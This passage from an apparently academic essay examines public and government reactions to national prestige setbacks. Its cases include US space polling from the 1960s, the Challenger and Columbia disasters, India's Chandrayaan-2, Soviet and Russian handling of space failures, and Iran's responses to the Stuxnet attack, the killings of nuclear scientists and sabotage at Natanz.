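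The wording of the questions explains part of the contradiction. According to a review of old polls in The New Atlantis, the space program was about twice as popular in Gallup's May 1961 survey when the question left out the cost. Respondents could say that being ahead was important without agreeing to pay for it. When pollsters asked in 1964 whether the country should "go all out" to beat the Russians to the moon, only 26 percent agreed and 66 percent said it was not too important. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found majorities against government funding for moon trips in almost every poll of the decade. July 1969, with astronauts on the moon, was the only time a majority (53 percent) said that Apollo was worth the money. Launius concludes that public demand was not the reason the government undertook Apollo.

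A 1962 survey by the Opinion Research Corporation is the best evidence that Kennedy's campaign theme later hurt him. Only 17 percent of respondents said he was fulfilling his pledge to raise American prestige, and the most common answer was that it had fallen since he took office. Schulman reads this as a sign that the public still held Kennedy to a high standard in space. But the questions were about prestige in general, and by then respondents also had the Bay of Pigs and other events to consider. Seventy-nine percent of the same sample thought he was doing a good job of strengthening national defense. His overall approval was also high, at 79 percent in March 1962 and 69 percent in a Gallup poll later that year. Most people who thought he had failed on prestige evidently did not turn against him for it.

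### Voters at home or opinion abroad

Schulman, who also tested the idea in survey experiments, argues that Kennedy could not treat the next Soviet success as a scientific curiosity and do nothing, because his campaign had taught voters to see such successes as American decline. Schulman does not claim that the campaign forced Kennedy to choose the moon. Wiesner recalled that Kennedy pressed him for something visible, either a lunar mission or something equally dramatic, and Schulman interprets this as a politician's need to be seen acting.

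Musgrave and Nexon rank the newly independent and other developing countries as the most important audience, America's main allies second and Americans last. Their evidence comes mostly from what officials told each other. In a memorandum of May 8, 1961, Webb and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wrote that the Soviets led in spectacular feats that won prestige, but that the United States was not behind in the scientific, commercial or military uses of space. They recommended missions aimed mainly at prestige. Kennedy's budget staff listed NASA with the military and foreign aid instead of with civilian agencies. In a taped meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told Webb that the moon landing mattered for "international political reasons" and that he was "not that interested in space".

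American officials had reason to worry about foreign opinion. An official survey in October 1961 found that 78 percent of Britons thought the Soviets led in space and 7 percent thought the Americans did. In France the figures were 80 and 2 percent.

Musgrave and Nexon also cite Apollo's poor poll numbers as evidence that domestic pressure mattered little. Schulman reasonably replies that voters can object to the program's cost and still not want to lose the space race. He adds that presidents rarely admit to making foreign policy for domestic reasons, so official papers would probably understate that motive. This is true, but it leaves him relying heavily on Sidey and later historians for what Kennedy felt.

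The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Fear of criticism at home helps explain why Kennedy gave up his calm within two days, while competition for foreign opinion better explains why he then chose a goal so large and easy for the whole world to understand. Even officials had trouble separating the domestic and foreign audiences. The U.S. Information Agency sent its October 1961 survey only to the White House and two other agencies because of its "obvious political combustibility", presumably because Kennedy's opponents could have used it as he had used such polls in 1960.

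*Time* described Gagarin's flight, the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and the approaching loss of Laos to communism as a month of setbacks rare in American history. *The Soviet Challenge Renewed* says that the invasion added to the sense that Kennedy had to act. The invasion cannot have started the search for a response, since the criticism in Congress and the Cabinet Room meeting both came earlier. But Day argues that Kennedy's admirers were wrong to place the decision before the invasion, and the letter to Johnson went out only after the invasion had failed.

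Eisenhower's experience also weakens the case that Kennedy's campaign was decisive. Eisenhower had not campaigned on lost prestige, but he also came under pressure after Sputnik and gave in to it, though on a much smaller scale. Any president would have felt pressure after the Soviet Union beat the United States to a second famous milestone in space. Kennedy's rhetoric probably increased that pressure, but one case is not enough to establish by how much.

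### Spending instead of confrontation

Kennedy relieved the pressure by spending on the American program and took no action against the Soviet one. As after Sputnik, there was no attacker to punish, and the columnists, congressmen and reporters who criticized him wanted only urgency, money and a victory. Schulman himself observes that status rhetoric may drive leaders to policies that are costly without being belligerent. Announcing and funding a Moon landing was enough to answer the critics, even though, as Barnhart notes, nobody expected one for at least eight years, by which time Kennedy would have left office.

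This response also made retreat harder, because a leader who raises a program's prestige after one setback has more to lose at the next. When costs rose in 1963, Kennedy again suggested exploring space jointly with the Soviet Union, but the proposal failed. Schulman attributes the failure to the image Kennedy had built around winning, although cooperation also depended on Soviet consent.

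## Space-program failures, admitted and concealed

No American president could have hidden a rival's successes, such as Sputnik and Gagarin's flight, but governments have more control over news of their own accidents and differ in how much they show the public. NASA broadcast its launches live, while the Soviet Union preferred to announce flights only after they had succeeded. In a few later cases, officials also had to decide whether to blame a foreign saboteur or a technical fault.

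### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board, including Christa McAuliffe, a teacher whose flight many schoolchildren were watching live. The shuttle was clearly a prestige program. Launius writes that foreigners asked what made the United States a superpower would quickly mention it, along with military and economic strength. In an interview with the University of Illinois News Bureau, the Cold War scholar Ned O'Gorman grouped the explosion with President Kennedy's assassination and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as moments when Americans together witnessed the violent destruction of a national symbol.

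In March 1986, 80 percent of Americans said shuttle flights should continue and 17 percent said they should not, according to Gallup's *Americans Want Space Shuttle Program to Go On* (2003). Fewer had strong confidence in NASA. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that, in the same poll, 38 percent had a great deal of confidence in the agency and 19 percent had little or none.

These polls could not show whether individuals had changed their minds. Jon Miller, who studies public attitudes toward science, had better evidence from a panel study, which surveyed the same people before the accident, immediately after it and five months later. His results, published in the journal *Space Policy* in 1987, showed that opinion had moved strongly in favor of the space program and the shuttle. People judged the benefits of space exploration more favorably against its costs, and their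 support for funding rose even more. Many expected flights to resume soon and only later understood how badly the accident had hurt the program. The next shuttle did not fly until September 1988.

Children remained enthusiastic too. NZPA's *American children remain fans of space projects* describes a New York Times/CBS News poll in which two-thirds of the children said they would like to travel in space, compared with half of their parents. The Young Astronauts Council, a network of space clubs, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that it had grown from 5,000 chapters to 12,000 since the accident, though it was only two years old and might have grown quickly anyway.

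President Ronald Reagan postponed his State of the Union address and spoke to the country that evening. "We don't hide our space program," he said, and promised that the flights would continue. He presented the openness that had made the failure so painful as another reason for pride. The National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a sympathetic history written within months of the accident, called the initial reaction "remarkably positive" and said Reagan had spoken for most Americans.

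The loss of the space shuttle Challenger also caused anger, mainly at NASA's managers. NASA had led the investigation itself after a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967. After Challenger, the White House decided within hours to appoint an outside commission, according to a history published by NASA. The commission found that cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket, and that engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching. A committee of the House of Representatives also blamed Congress and the administration for pressing NASA to fly 24 missions a year. The journalist Malcolm McConnell claimed that NASA had hurried the launch so that Reagan could mention it in his speech that night, but NASA denied this. If the public had accepted McConnell's claim, they would have held Reagan responsible for the deaths because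 he had used the shuttle for prestige.

### Columbia and the failed Mars missions

The shuttle Columbia broke apart over Texas on February 1, 2003, as it returned from orbit, killing another seven astronauts. The next day Gallup found that 82 percent of Americans wanted the shuttle program to continue, almost the same share as in 1986. Seventy-one percent said they had thought something like this would happen again sooner or later. Miller said in a radio report carried by WUSF (2011) that before Challenger most people had believed such a thing would never happen, and that a second disaster was less of a shock to people who knew spacecraft sometimes fail.

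The table below shows the answers, in percent, to a funding question that Gallup repeated for two decades, as reported in its *Support for Space Program Funding High by Historical Standards*. In the question, Gallup reminded people that taxes pay for government spending.

| Date of poll | Increase space spending | Keep it level | Reduce or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 1984 | 21 | 48 | 28 |
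| January 1986, after Challenger | 26 | 50 | 19 |
| May 1991 | 21 | 44 | 31 |
| September 1993, after the loss of Mars Observer | 9 | 37 | 51 |
| December 1999, after two failed Mars missions | 16 | 49 | 34 |
| February 2003, after Columbia | 25 | 49 | 24 |
| August 2003 | 24 | 51 | 24 |

Public support for more space funding was higher after the Challenger and Columbia shuttle disasters than in the last poll before each. The comparison is weaker for Columbia, because the earlier poll was more than three years old and the attacks of September 2001 came in between. Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing more funding. In August 2003, 60 percent said they would rather increase spending on national defense than continue to fund the space program, and 74 percent said the same of healthcare.

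Failures in which nobody died had a different effect. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an unmanned probe, in August 1993. The next month, Gallup found that 43 percent of Americans thought NASA was doing an excellent or good job, down from 64 percent in 1991, and that a majority, unusually, wanted to cut its budget. Astronauts repaired the Hubble Space Telescope that December, and the rating rose to 61 percent. It fell again in 1999, from 64 percent in July to 53 percent in December, after NASA lost two more Mars probes. A book of historical studies from NASA (2016) cites a Gallup analyst's conclusion that confidence in the agency reacts measurably to news. The lost probe cannot explain the whole fall between 1991 and 1993, because other events occurred in the two years between the polls, but the 1999 drop took only five months.

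The shuttle lost public support in 2005 over a flight whose crew returned safely. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had fatally damaged Columbia's wing, and engineers had spent more than two years working on the fault. When Discovery launched that July, a large piece of foam broke off again. In June, Gallup (2005) found that 74 percent wanted the shuttle program to continue. After the launch, only 59 percent told CBS News that it was worth continuing, which CBS called a new low, according to The Japan Times' *He hops onto a shuttle jumps off to a media shuffle* (2005). Part of that gap is due to wording, since people may accept that a program should continue without thinking it worth the trouble.

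Americans therefore seem to have been more forgiving when astronauts died than when machines failed. Grief for the crews probably discouraged criticism, and ending the program could have looked like a betrayal of them. But deaths did not always make a program more popular. In April 1967, soon after the Apollo 1 fire, a Harris poll found that 33 percent thought the space program worth $4 billion a year and 55 percent did not. In June 1969, after a series of successes and shortly before the first moon landing, the figures were 35 and 56 percent.

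Neither shuttle disaster did lasting harm to the program's standing. *Would you go to the moon?*, Edwards-Levy's review of old polls, shows that the share of Americans who thought the space program justified its costs rose from 41 percent in 1979 to 64 percent around 2019. But sabotage that wrecked machinery and killed nobody would resemble the lost Mars probes more than Challenger, so officials could not count on mourning to protect them from charges of incompetence.

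Gallup's 2003 poll also found that 12 percent of respondents thought terrorists had definitely or probably destroyed Columbia, although officials had said there was no sign of an attack. That is a fairly low figure, given that the country was on alert after September 11 and the crew included the first Israeli astronaut. Most people accepted the official account within a day.

### Chandrayaan-2

India's failed attempt to land on the moon in September 2019 brought an outpouring of sympathy, even though the spacecraft carried no crew. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) had sent an orbiter and a lander on the mission, called Chandrayaan-2. Prime Minister Narendra Modi went to the control center in Bengaluru to watch the landing with schoolchildren who had won a quiz, and television channels carried it live in the early hours of September 7. The lander stopped sending signals about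 two kilometers above the surface.

Modi responded to the bad news himself. He told the engineers that night that the country was proud of them, and said in a televised speech the next morning that the best was yet to come. As he was leaving, ISRO's chairman, K. Sivan, began to cry, and Modi held him for some time in front of the cameras. Pictures of the embrace soon became better known than anything about the lander.

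Opposition politicians had little to gain from attacking weeping scientists. The day before the failure, Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, had complained that the government was using the mission to distract people from the weak economy. Afterward Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party, congratulated ISRO and said its work had not been in vain. Pakistan's science minister mocked India on Twitter, which gave Indians a foreign target for their anger, though nobody accused Pakistan of causing the crash. This evidence comes from politicians, news reports and social media rather than polls, so it shows that politicians gained little from criticizing the mission publicly, but not how many Indians privately thought the money was wasted.

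Siddiqi (2008), in *Spaceflight in the National Imagination*, offers one reason for the sympathy. He finds that every country able to launch its own satellites tells its people that the achievement is home-grown. Indian engineers say they built their first satellite launcher, which flew successfully in 1980, by themselves because other countries refused to sell them the technology. Siddiqi points out that work on the launcher began before the main international controls on missile technology, and that foreign collaboration contributed a good deal to it. But the story of self-reliance makes ISRO's engineers national heroes who succeed with little money and no help. People who admire them for that are likely to forgive a failed first attempt at something only three countries had done. NASA did not have that excuse for its failures in 1993 and 1999, because it had already landed on Mars in 1976.

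ISRO was much less open about why the landing failed than about the failure itself. Within hours it said that the mission had achieved 90 to 95 percent of its objectives, a figure it could defend because the orbiter was working well. In November a minister told parliament in a written answer that the lander had braked incorrectly and "hard landed" within 500 meters of its target. ISRO kept the investigators' full report private. The government shared the public's disappointment while playing down the failure, and this does not seem to have hurt it.

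The government approved a second attempt within months. For Chandrayaan-3, engineers studied how a landing could go wrong, strengthened the lander's legs, added fuel and allowed a much larger landing area. ISRO's next chairman, S. Somanath, did not explain in detail until 2023, shortly before the new launch, how errors had built up during the 2019 descent. Chandrayaan-3 landed on August 23, 2023. Modi appeared by video link from South Africa, waving a small flag, and later declared the date National Space Day. The landing let Indian politicians describe the 2019 failure as a step toward success, an outcome that a government cannot promise its people just after a setback.

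### Soviet secrecy

The Soviet Union tried to avoid such public failures. It normally announced a space launch only after the craft had reached orbit. When a probe bound for the moon or a planet got stuck in Earth orbit, officials often gave it a numbered Kosmos name, like a routine satellite, so the Soviet public did not know it should have gone further. Before Gagarin's flight, the state news agency, TASS, received sealed announcements for different outcomes, including his death. Siddiqi describes the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, as the program's founding father in Russian memory, but the public did not know who he was until he died in 1966.

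On October 24, 1960, technicians at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan were repairing a fully fueled R-16, a new intercontinental missile, when its second-stage engine ignited. The fire killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, who had been sitting near the rocket to hurry the work along. Estimates of the death toll range from fewer than 80 to more than 120. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and said nothing about the others. An Italian news agency reported the disaster later that year, but Soviet readers first learned of it from the magazine *Ogonyok* in 1989.

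Prestige was only one motive for this lie. The R-16 was a weapon, and any government would have hesitated to tell an enemy that its new missile did not work. Nikita Khrushchev was also boasting about Soviet missile strength at the time, so the truth would have hurt both security and reputation.

**The N1 moon rocket.** The N1 shows more clearly what secrecy did for prestige. The Soviet counterpart of the American Saturn V, it was about 105 meters tall, with 30 engines in its first stage. All four of its test launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed. In the second, on July 3, 1969, the rocket fell back onto its pad and destroyed it, less than three weeks before Americans walked on the moon. The Soviet government ended the program in the mid-1970s without ever telling its citizens that the rocket existed. It had never announced a plan to land cosmonauts on the moon, so it could let people believe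 that it had not been racing the Americans, and some Western commentators did believe this.

The secret was kept mainly from the public. American reconnaissance satellites had photographed the N1 and its ruined pad, but Washington kept the pictures classified to protect secrets about its satellites. This resembles the tacit collusion that Carson describes in limited wars, although Washington was not trying to prevent escalation. A government can therefore hide a failure from its own people even when its main rival knows about it.

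Secrecy also had limits, because the government could not explain away a missing crew once it had announced a manned flight. It admitted the death of Vladimir Komarov when his spacecraft crashed on landing in 1967, and the deaths of three cosmonauts during their return from a space station in 1971. All four received state funerals, and large crowds came to pay their respects. The dead cosmonauts thus became national heroes in the Soviet Union too, which suggests that the leadership could have acknowledged other accidents with less damage than it feared. The failure of the N1 was harder to admit, because it would have meant admitting a loss to the United States, and there were no dead cosmonauts to honor.

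The newspaper *Izvestia* told the story of the Soviet moon program in August 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness had weakened censorship. By then the leaders responsible for the program were dead or retired, so voters could not punish them. The disclosure instead hurt their successors in the space program, who were defending their budget in a failing economy while politicians such as Boris Yeltsin called for space projects to wait. It gave critics an example of money spent in secret on nothing, but the economic crisis would have threatened the budget anyway, and no polls separate the two effects.

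Concealment had also done earlier, more visible harm. Because the Soviet government was known to hide accidents, people abroad believed stories about cosmonauts who had supposedly died in space before Gagarin. There has never been good evidence for these stories. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in a test chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. The Soviet press revealed this only in 1986, and some American commentators then argued that knowing about it might have prevented the similar fire in Apollo 1. NASA already had warnings about oxygen fires, so it is uncertain whether the knowledge would have made a difference.

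### China

China has moved partway from the Soviet practice to the American one. In October 2003, state television dropped its plan to show the country's first manned launch live, and viewers saw it only after the astronaut was safely in orbit. Two years later it broadcast the second manned launch live. When a Long March 5 rocket failed in July 2017 during a live broadcast, the state news agency reported the failure the same day.

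China's Communist Party has made space a matter of national pride. The political scientist Lincoln Hines says in *The Politics of China's Space Power* (The Diplomat, 2021) that each success lets the Party argue that it is restoring the international standing China lost in its "Century of Humiliation", the period of foreign domination that began in the 1840s. The government has created a national space day, and astronauts appear in parades and in the televised Lunar New Year gala.

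Chinese opinion on space was largely unmeasured until Hines, in *Public Opinion and China's Space Ambitions*, reported an online survey of 1,482 people that he had matched to China's internet users on key demographic traits. His main results were these:

- 85 percent agreed that a space race with the United States was inevitable.
- 73 percent agreed that the United States threatened China's security in space.
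- 75 percent agreed that the two countries should cooperate in space exploration.
- 81 percent wanted China to approve a ban on space weapons.

Most respondents also supported investing in human spaceflight and deep space exploration, according to a summary quoted by Go Taikonauts (2022), a site that follows the Chinese space program. Hines concludes that Chinese leaders could use talk of a race or an American threat to justify more spending, but that they would face no political penalty at home for cooperating with Washington.

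The survey did not ask how people would react to a failure. Three-quarters of respondents saw the United States as a threat in space, so many of them might suspect it of sabotage if a Chinese spacecraft failed mysteriously. This is a guess, because people can consider a country a threat without blaming it for a particular explosion. Hines warns that his survey captures opinion at only one moment, and that respondents may have been repeating what officials and the media had told them. If so, the government could calm suspicions of sabotage as easily as it could encourage them.

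The Royal Australian Air Force says thousands of people on the island of Hainan watched the launch of a Long March 7A rocket and cheered even after it exploded in midair. The cheering might show that they were proud of the program despite the failure, but people watching from a distance may not have realized that anything had gone wrong.

### Russian hints of sabotage

Unlike most space powers, Russia has a habit of suggesting that foreigners may have caused its failures. In November 2011 it launched Phobos-Grunt, a probe meant to bring back soil from a moon of Mars. The engines did not fire, and the probe stayed in Earth orbit until it fell into the atmosphere in January 2012. It was Russia's first interplanetary mission in 15 years and followed a string of failed launches. President Dmitry Medvedev had warned that those responsible might face fines, disciplinary action or even criminal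 charges.

Shortly before the Phobos-Grunt probe came down, the head of the Russian space agency, Vladimir Popovkin, told *Izvestia* that Russian craft often seemed to fail over the side of the Earth that was out of view of Russian ground stations. He said that he did not want to accuse anyone, but that powerful means of interfering with spacecraft existed. Other Russians suggested that an American radar had disabled the probe by accident. The official investigation soon rejected foreign interference as the cause. It concluded that the onboard computers had restarted, probably because of cosmic radiation, and blamed inadequate electronics.

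Popovkin's hint was probably meant more for Medvedev than for the public. An official whose superiors want someone to punish gains time by suggesting that the culprit might be abroad. The hint did little for Russia's prestige, since it meant the country had failed either to build a working probe or to protect one. It also created no pressure to retaliate, because he named no state and the government did not adopt his theory.

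In August 2018 air began leaking from the International Space Station, and the crew found a hole about two millimeters wide in a docked Russian Soyuz spacecraft and sealed it with epoxy. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, said that someone had drilled the hole with an unsteady hand, either on earth or in space. The newspaper *Kommersant* reported that investigators were considering whether an American astronaut had drilled it to force an early return to earth. The simplest explanation was that a factory worker had drilled in the wrong place and covered up the mistake.

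NASA and the Russian agency issued a joint statement the next day asking people not to speculate. In 2019 Rogozin said his agency knew what had happened but would not tell. In 2021 TASS quoted an unnamed official who accused the American astronaut Serena Auñón-Chancellor of drilling the hole during a personal crisis. NASA rejected the accusation and defended her. The Russian agency never published its conclusion.

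The accusation drew attention away from a Russian factory but angered a partner that Russia needed to run the station. Drilling through the wall of an occupied spacecraft would be a very serious act, yet Russia did not end the partnership. Officials who believed the story would have had to do more about it. Such a claim can satisfy patriotic readers without committing the government to anything, provided it comes from newspapers and unnamed sources and never becomes an official charge.

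Russia's Luna-25 probe crashed into the moon on August 19, 2023. Relations with the West were far worse than in 2011 or 2018, and officials could easily have invented a foreign culprit. Instead, Yuri Borisov, the new head of Roscosmos, said that an engine had fired for too long and that Russia had lost expertise during nearly 50 years without moon missions. This put much of the blame on earlier governments. India's Chandrayaan-3 landed on the moon four days after the crash.

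### The explosion at Semnan

Iran had much better grounds than Russia for suspecting sabotage, but its government still called a 2019 launchpad explosion an accident. On August 29, a Safir rocket blew up at the Imam Khomeini Space Center in Semnan province while technicians were preparing it for launch. It was the third failure that year, after rockets failed to put satellites into orbit in January and February. In February the *New York Times* had reported that the United States was running a secret program to sabotage Iranian missiles and rockets. It noted that about two-thirds of Iran's attempts to reach orbit over the previous decade had failed, compared with about 5 percent of similar launches worldwide.

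Commercial satellite pictures showed smoke rising from the launch pad the same day. On August 30 President Donald Trump posted a far sharper image on Twitter, apparently from a classified American spy satellite. He wrote that the United States "was not involved in the catastrophic accident" and wished Iran good luck in finding out what had happened. The post also publicized the failure, which Iran could no longer conceal, and showed Iranians how closely the United States was watching.

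Iran's communications minister, Mohammad-Javad Azari Jahromi, replied to Trump with a good-morning message and a photograph of himself beside the satellite that many people thought the explosion had destroyed. On September 2 a government spokesman, Ali Rabiei, confirmed the explosion and ruled out sabotage, saying that experts blamed a technical fault.

Either explanation would have hurt Iran's image. A technical fault suggested that its engineers had failed for the third time in a year, while sabotage suggested that its enemies could reach a guarded launch site and raised the question of how Iran would respond. Blaming sabotage was more dangerous that summer because Iran had shot down an American drone in June, and Trump had said he called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. By blaming a technical fault, the government avoided any obligation to respond. Jahromi's photograph also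 allowed it to say that the valuable part of the mission had survived.

The spokesman may have been telling the truth. A young program that prepares rockets in a hurry will lose some of them, and there is no public proof that anyone tampered with this one. But some Iranians may have found his explanation hard to believe after two other failures and the report of an American sabotage program.

Public reaction in Iran is hard to judge because the state controlled broadcasting, and because American sanctions and inflation troubled most people far more than a small satellite launcher. No visible movement demanded revenge or an end to the program. In February 2020, when another satellite failed to reach orbit, Jahromi admitted it within hours and promised more launches. That April the Revolutionary Guards, the country's elite military force, put their first satellite into orbit. Iran could treat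 the explosion as a delay because it lost one rocket and no satellite. Its leaders had more at stake when explosions damaged their nuclear sites, where sabotage was harder to deny.

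## Covert damage to Iran's nuclear program, 2010 to 2021

Iran's nuclear program centers on enriching uranium, using fast-spinning centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for a power station needs a few percent, and a bomb normally needs about 90 percent. Between 2010 and 2021, saboteurs repeatedly damaged Iran's centrifuges and assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists. Iran and most outside experts blamed Israel, sometimes acting with American help, but neither country formally accepted responsibility at the time. Each time, Iran's government had to decide how much to admit about an attack on a program it had taught its people to be proud of.

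### How enrichment became a source of pride

Iran's last shah planned a large network of nuclear power stations, but the 1979 revolution halted most of the work. The Islamic Republic later revived it and built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which it kept secret from the public until an exiled opposition group exposed the site in 2002. Officials then defended the plant by appealing to rights and science. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran signed in 1968, recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and crowds at official rallies turned this phrase into a slogan.

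On April 11, 2006, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced on television that Iran had enriched uranium to 3.5 percent and joined the world's nuclear countries. Dancers in traditional dress held up vials that supposedly contained the enriched uranium. The engineers had used only 164 centrifuges, far too few to supply a power station, but they had crossed a clear threshold, which O'Neill thinks prestige needs. The government made April 9 National Nuclear Technology Day, when presidents show off new equipment, and in 2007 the central bank issued a banknote with an atomic symbol over a map of Iran. Officials compared the program to the 1951 nationalization of the British-controlled oil industry. They also told newspapers how to cover nuclear policy, so Iranians seldom read an open argument about whether the program was worthwhile.

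Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025), in *Iranian Public Opinion in the Early Days of the Pezeshkian Administration*, put the percentage of Iranians who supported the nuclear program in the low 90s from 2009 to 2018 and in the mid-80s for a few years after that. But people can consider a program important without being willing to suffer for it.

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, tried to measure the strength of this attachment by testing whether Iranians treated the program as a "sacred value", something people refuse to trade for material benefits. An earlier pilot, *Emerging sacred values in Iran* (2009), had suggested that even a recent political issue could become one, but it had only 72 participants, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010). The new study recruited 1,997 Iranians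 online and asked 1,418 of them about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. Fourteen percent of the energy group and 13 percent of the weapons group said that Iran should not stop the program however great the benefits, which the study counted as holding a sacred value.

Each participant then judged one of three imaginary deals. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both hand their nuclear facilities to the United Nations. The second added $40 billion in aid for Iran, and the third threatened Iran with more sanctions if it refused. Participants who held nuclear energy sacred approved of the deal less when it came with money or a threat, and expected it to make Iranians angrier. Someone weighing costs and benefits should instead like the deal better with the money, or at least find it harder to reject under threat. Other participants reacted to all three deals in much the same way.

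This backfire effect did not appear for weapons. Participants also rated nuclear energy as more necessary than weapons for Iran to be treated with respect, which fits the idea of a prestige program. But the difference between the energy and weapons groups did not reach the usual standard of statistical significance, so the contrast is only suggestive. The sample was also far from typical, since 83 percent of participants were men, more than three-quarters had a degree and over 40 percent lived abroad.

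Iranians who held the program sacred were more religious and more nationalistic than others, and more likely to prefer the Islamic Republic's flag to older ones. They were probably the most likely to want revenge for sabotage, but they may also have been the most willing to believe a government that said the damage was small. Their devotion could therefore have made it either harder or easier for the government to stay silent.

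### Stuxnet and the killing of scientists

Stuxnet was malicious software that changed the speed of industrial motors while hiding from the operators. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found from international inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out poor manufacturing.

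A Belarusian security company discovered the software in June 2010. Iran at first admitted only that it had infected the personal computers of workers at the Bushehr power station. On November 23 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites but that vigilant staff had stopped it from doing any harm. Six days later Ahmadinejad contradicted him, telling a press conference that enemies had "succeeded in creating problems for a limited number of our centrifuges" and that Iranian specialists had solved the problem (Zetter, *Iran*, 2010). He blamed Israel and the West but did not mention Natanz.

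*A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, calls this admission out of character for a government that was normally secretive about its nuclear program. Ahmadinejad may have decided that nobody would believe a flat denial, because foreign researchers had analyzed the software and inspectors had just reported that enrichment at Natanz had temporarily stopped.

A commentary carried by Good Morning America argued that secrecy had spared Iran's government domestic pressure to retaliate, and warned that it might retaliate now that Iran's president had admitted the attack. Iran did not retaliate openly, even after the *New York Times* reported in June 2012 that President Barack Obama had ordered the cyberattacks. *Forecasting Iranian Government Responses to Cyberattacks* attributes to Iran a series of attacks that disrupted American banks between 2011 and 2013. Possible motives include revenge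 for Stuxnet and anger at American sanctions. Iran denied involvement, so if the attacks were revenge, the Iranian public could not credit the government for them.

On the day of Ahmadinejad's admission, attackers on motorcycles attached magnetic bombs to the cars of two nuclear scientists in Tehran, killing Majid Shahriari and wounding Fereydoun Abbasi. A bomb had killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi that January. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, and another car bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a manager at Natanz, in January 2012.

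The government spoke much more openly about killed scientists than about damaged machines, and it usually accused Israel and the United States within hours. It honored the victims as martyrs, and Tasnim's *Cause of Accident in Iran's Natanz Nuclear Site Identified* (2020) refers to the Natanz plant by Ahmadi Roshan's name. Abbasi became head of the atomic energy organization. Officials could hardly conceal a bombing in a Tehran street, and people could mourn a murdered scientist, as they would a dead astronaut, rather than criticize the program for failing.

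Some opposition supporters suspected the government of killing Ali-Mohammadi, who had backed the reformist candidate in the disputed 2009 election. In 2012 Iran hanged a man convicted of murdering him for Israel. In February 2012, bombers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement. If Israel was right, Iran retaliated covertly, in a way that allowed it to deny responsibility.

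### The Natanz explosion of July 2020

On July 2, 2020, an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. AFP's *Iran says identifies cause of nuclear 'accident'* (2020) reported that officials first described an accident at a warehouse under construction. They also said it had done little damage. The next day the Supreme National Security Council said it knew the cause but would reveal it only at the proper time.

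Satellite pictures soon made the first account untenable. By July 5 the atomic energy organization's spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, had admitted "significant damage" that could slow centrifuge development, and promised a bigger building with better equipment (Reuters, *Iran hints a cyber attack caused fire at nuclear facility*, The Christian Science Monitor, 2020).

State media had meanwhile begun to hint at a foreign culprit. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says that within hours the official news agency, IRNA, accused Israel and the United States of crossing "red lines". Reuters, however, reported that IRNA discussed possible sabotage by the two countries without directly accusing either. The head of civil defense promised retaliation if investigators proved an attack. Members of parliament who visited the site concluded there had been a security breach.

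Iran first confirmed sabotage on August 23, more than seven weeks after the explosion, according to Radio Farda's *Iran Admits June Explosion At Nuclear Facility Was 'Sabotage'* (2020). Kamalvandi still named nobody. Two weeks later he said that security agencies knew the culprits, their motives and their methods, but he declined to elaborate, according to IRNA's *AEOI Spokesman* (2020). Iran had moved from what Baram calls partial concealment to disclosure without attribution. This let officials sound firm while still deciding for themselves whether to retaliate.

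The explosion was one of about 20 fires and blasts in Iran that summer. The government attributed most of them to gas leaks or faulty equipment, and USIP found little evidence that they were connected. Some were surely ordinary accidents, but each made it harder for Iranians to know what to believe.

### Fakhrizadeh and the Natanz blackout

On November 27, 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a road east of Tehran. Western intelligence agencies considered him the chief of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. The foreign minister suggested the same day that Israel was involved. President Hassan Rouhani blamed Israel directly the next morning and promised a response at the proper time, but added that Iran was too wise to fall into an Israeli trap. A commentator in the hardline newspaper *Kayhan* urged an attack on the Israeli port of Haifa that would kill many people. Iran's supreme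 leader, Ali Khamenei, called for punishing the killers and continuing Fakhrizadeh's work, but Iran did not openly strike Israel in response.

On December 1, parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 percent and threatened to restrict international inspections unless other countries quickly gave Iran relief from sanctions. Rasanah, a Saudi-based institute, gives the law's title as "Strategic Action to Annul Sanctions and Defend the Iranian Nation's Interests". Rouhani opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy, but in January 2021 Iran began enriching to 20 percent.

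Fakhrizadeh's killing gave the law's supporters an opportunity more than a motive. Conservatives had won the parliamentary election in February 2020 and were already considering such a law that autumn. The Cipher Brief also notes that hardliners in parliament were working on it before he died. Their main grievance was the US withdrawal in 2018 from the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran had limited enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

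On April 10, 2021, Rouhani marked National Nuclear Technology Day by starting up new centrifuges at Natanz in a televised ceremony. The next day, an attack on the plant's power supply stopped enrichment there. Kamalvandi first called the incident an electrical accident, but within hours Salehi, again head of the atomic energy organization, called it nuclear terrorism. On April 12, the foreign minister blamed Israel and promised revenge. By then, Israeli news media were reporting that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was responsible.

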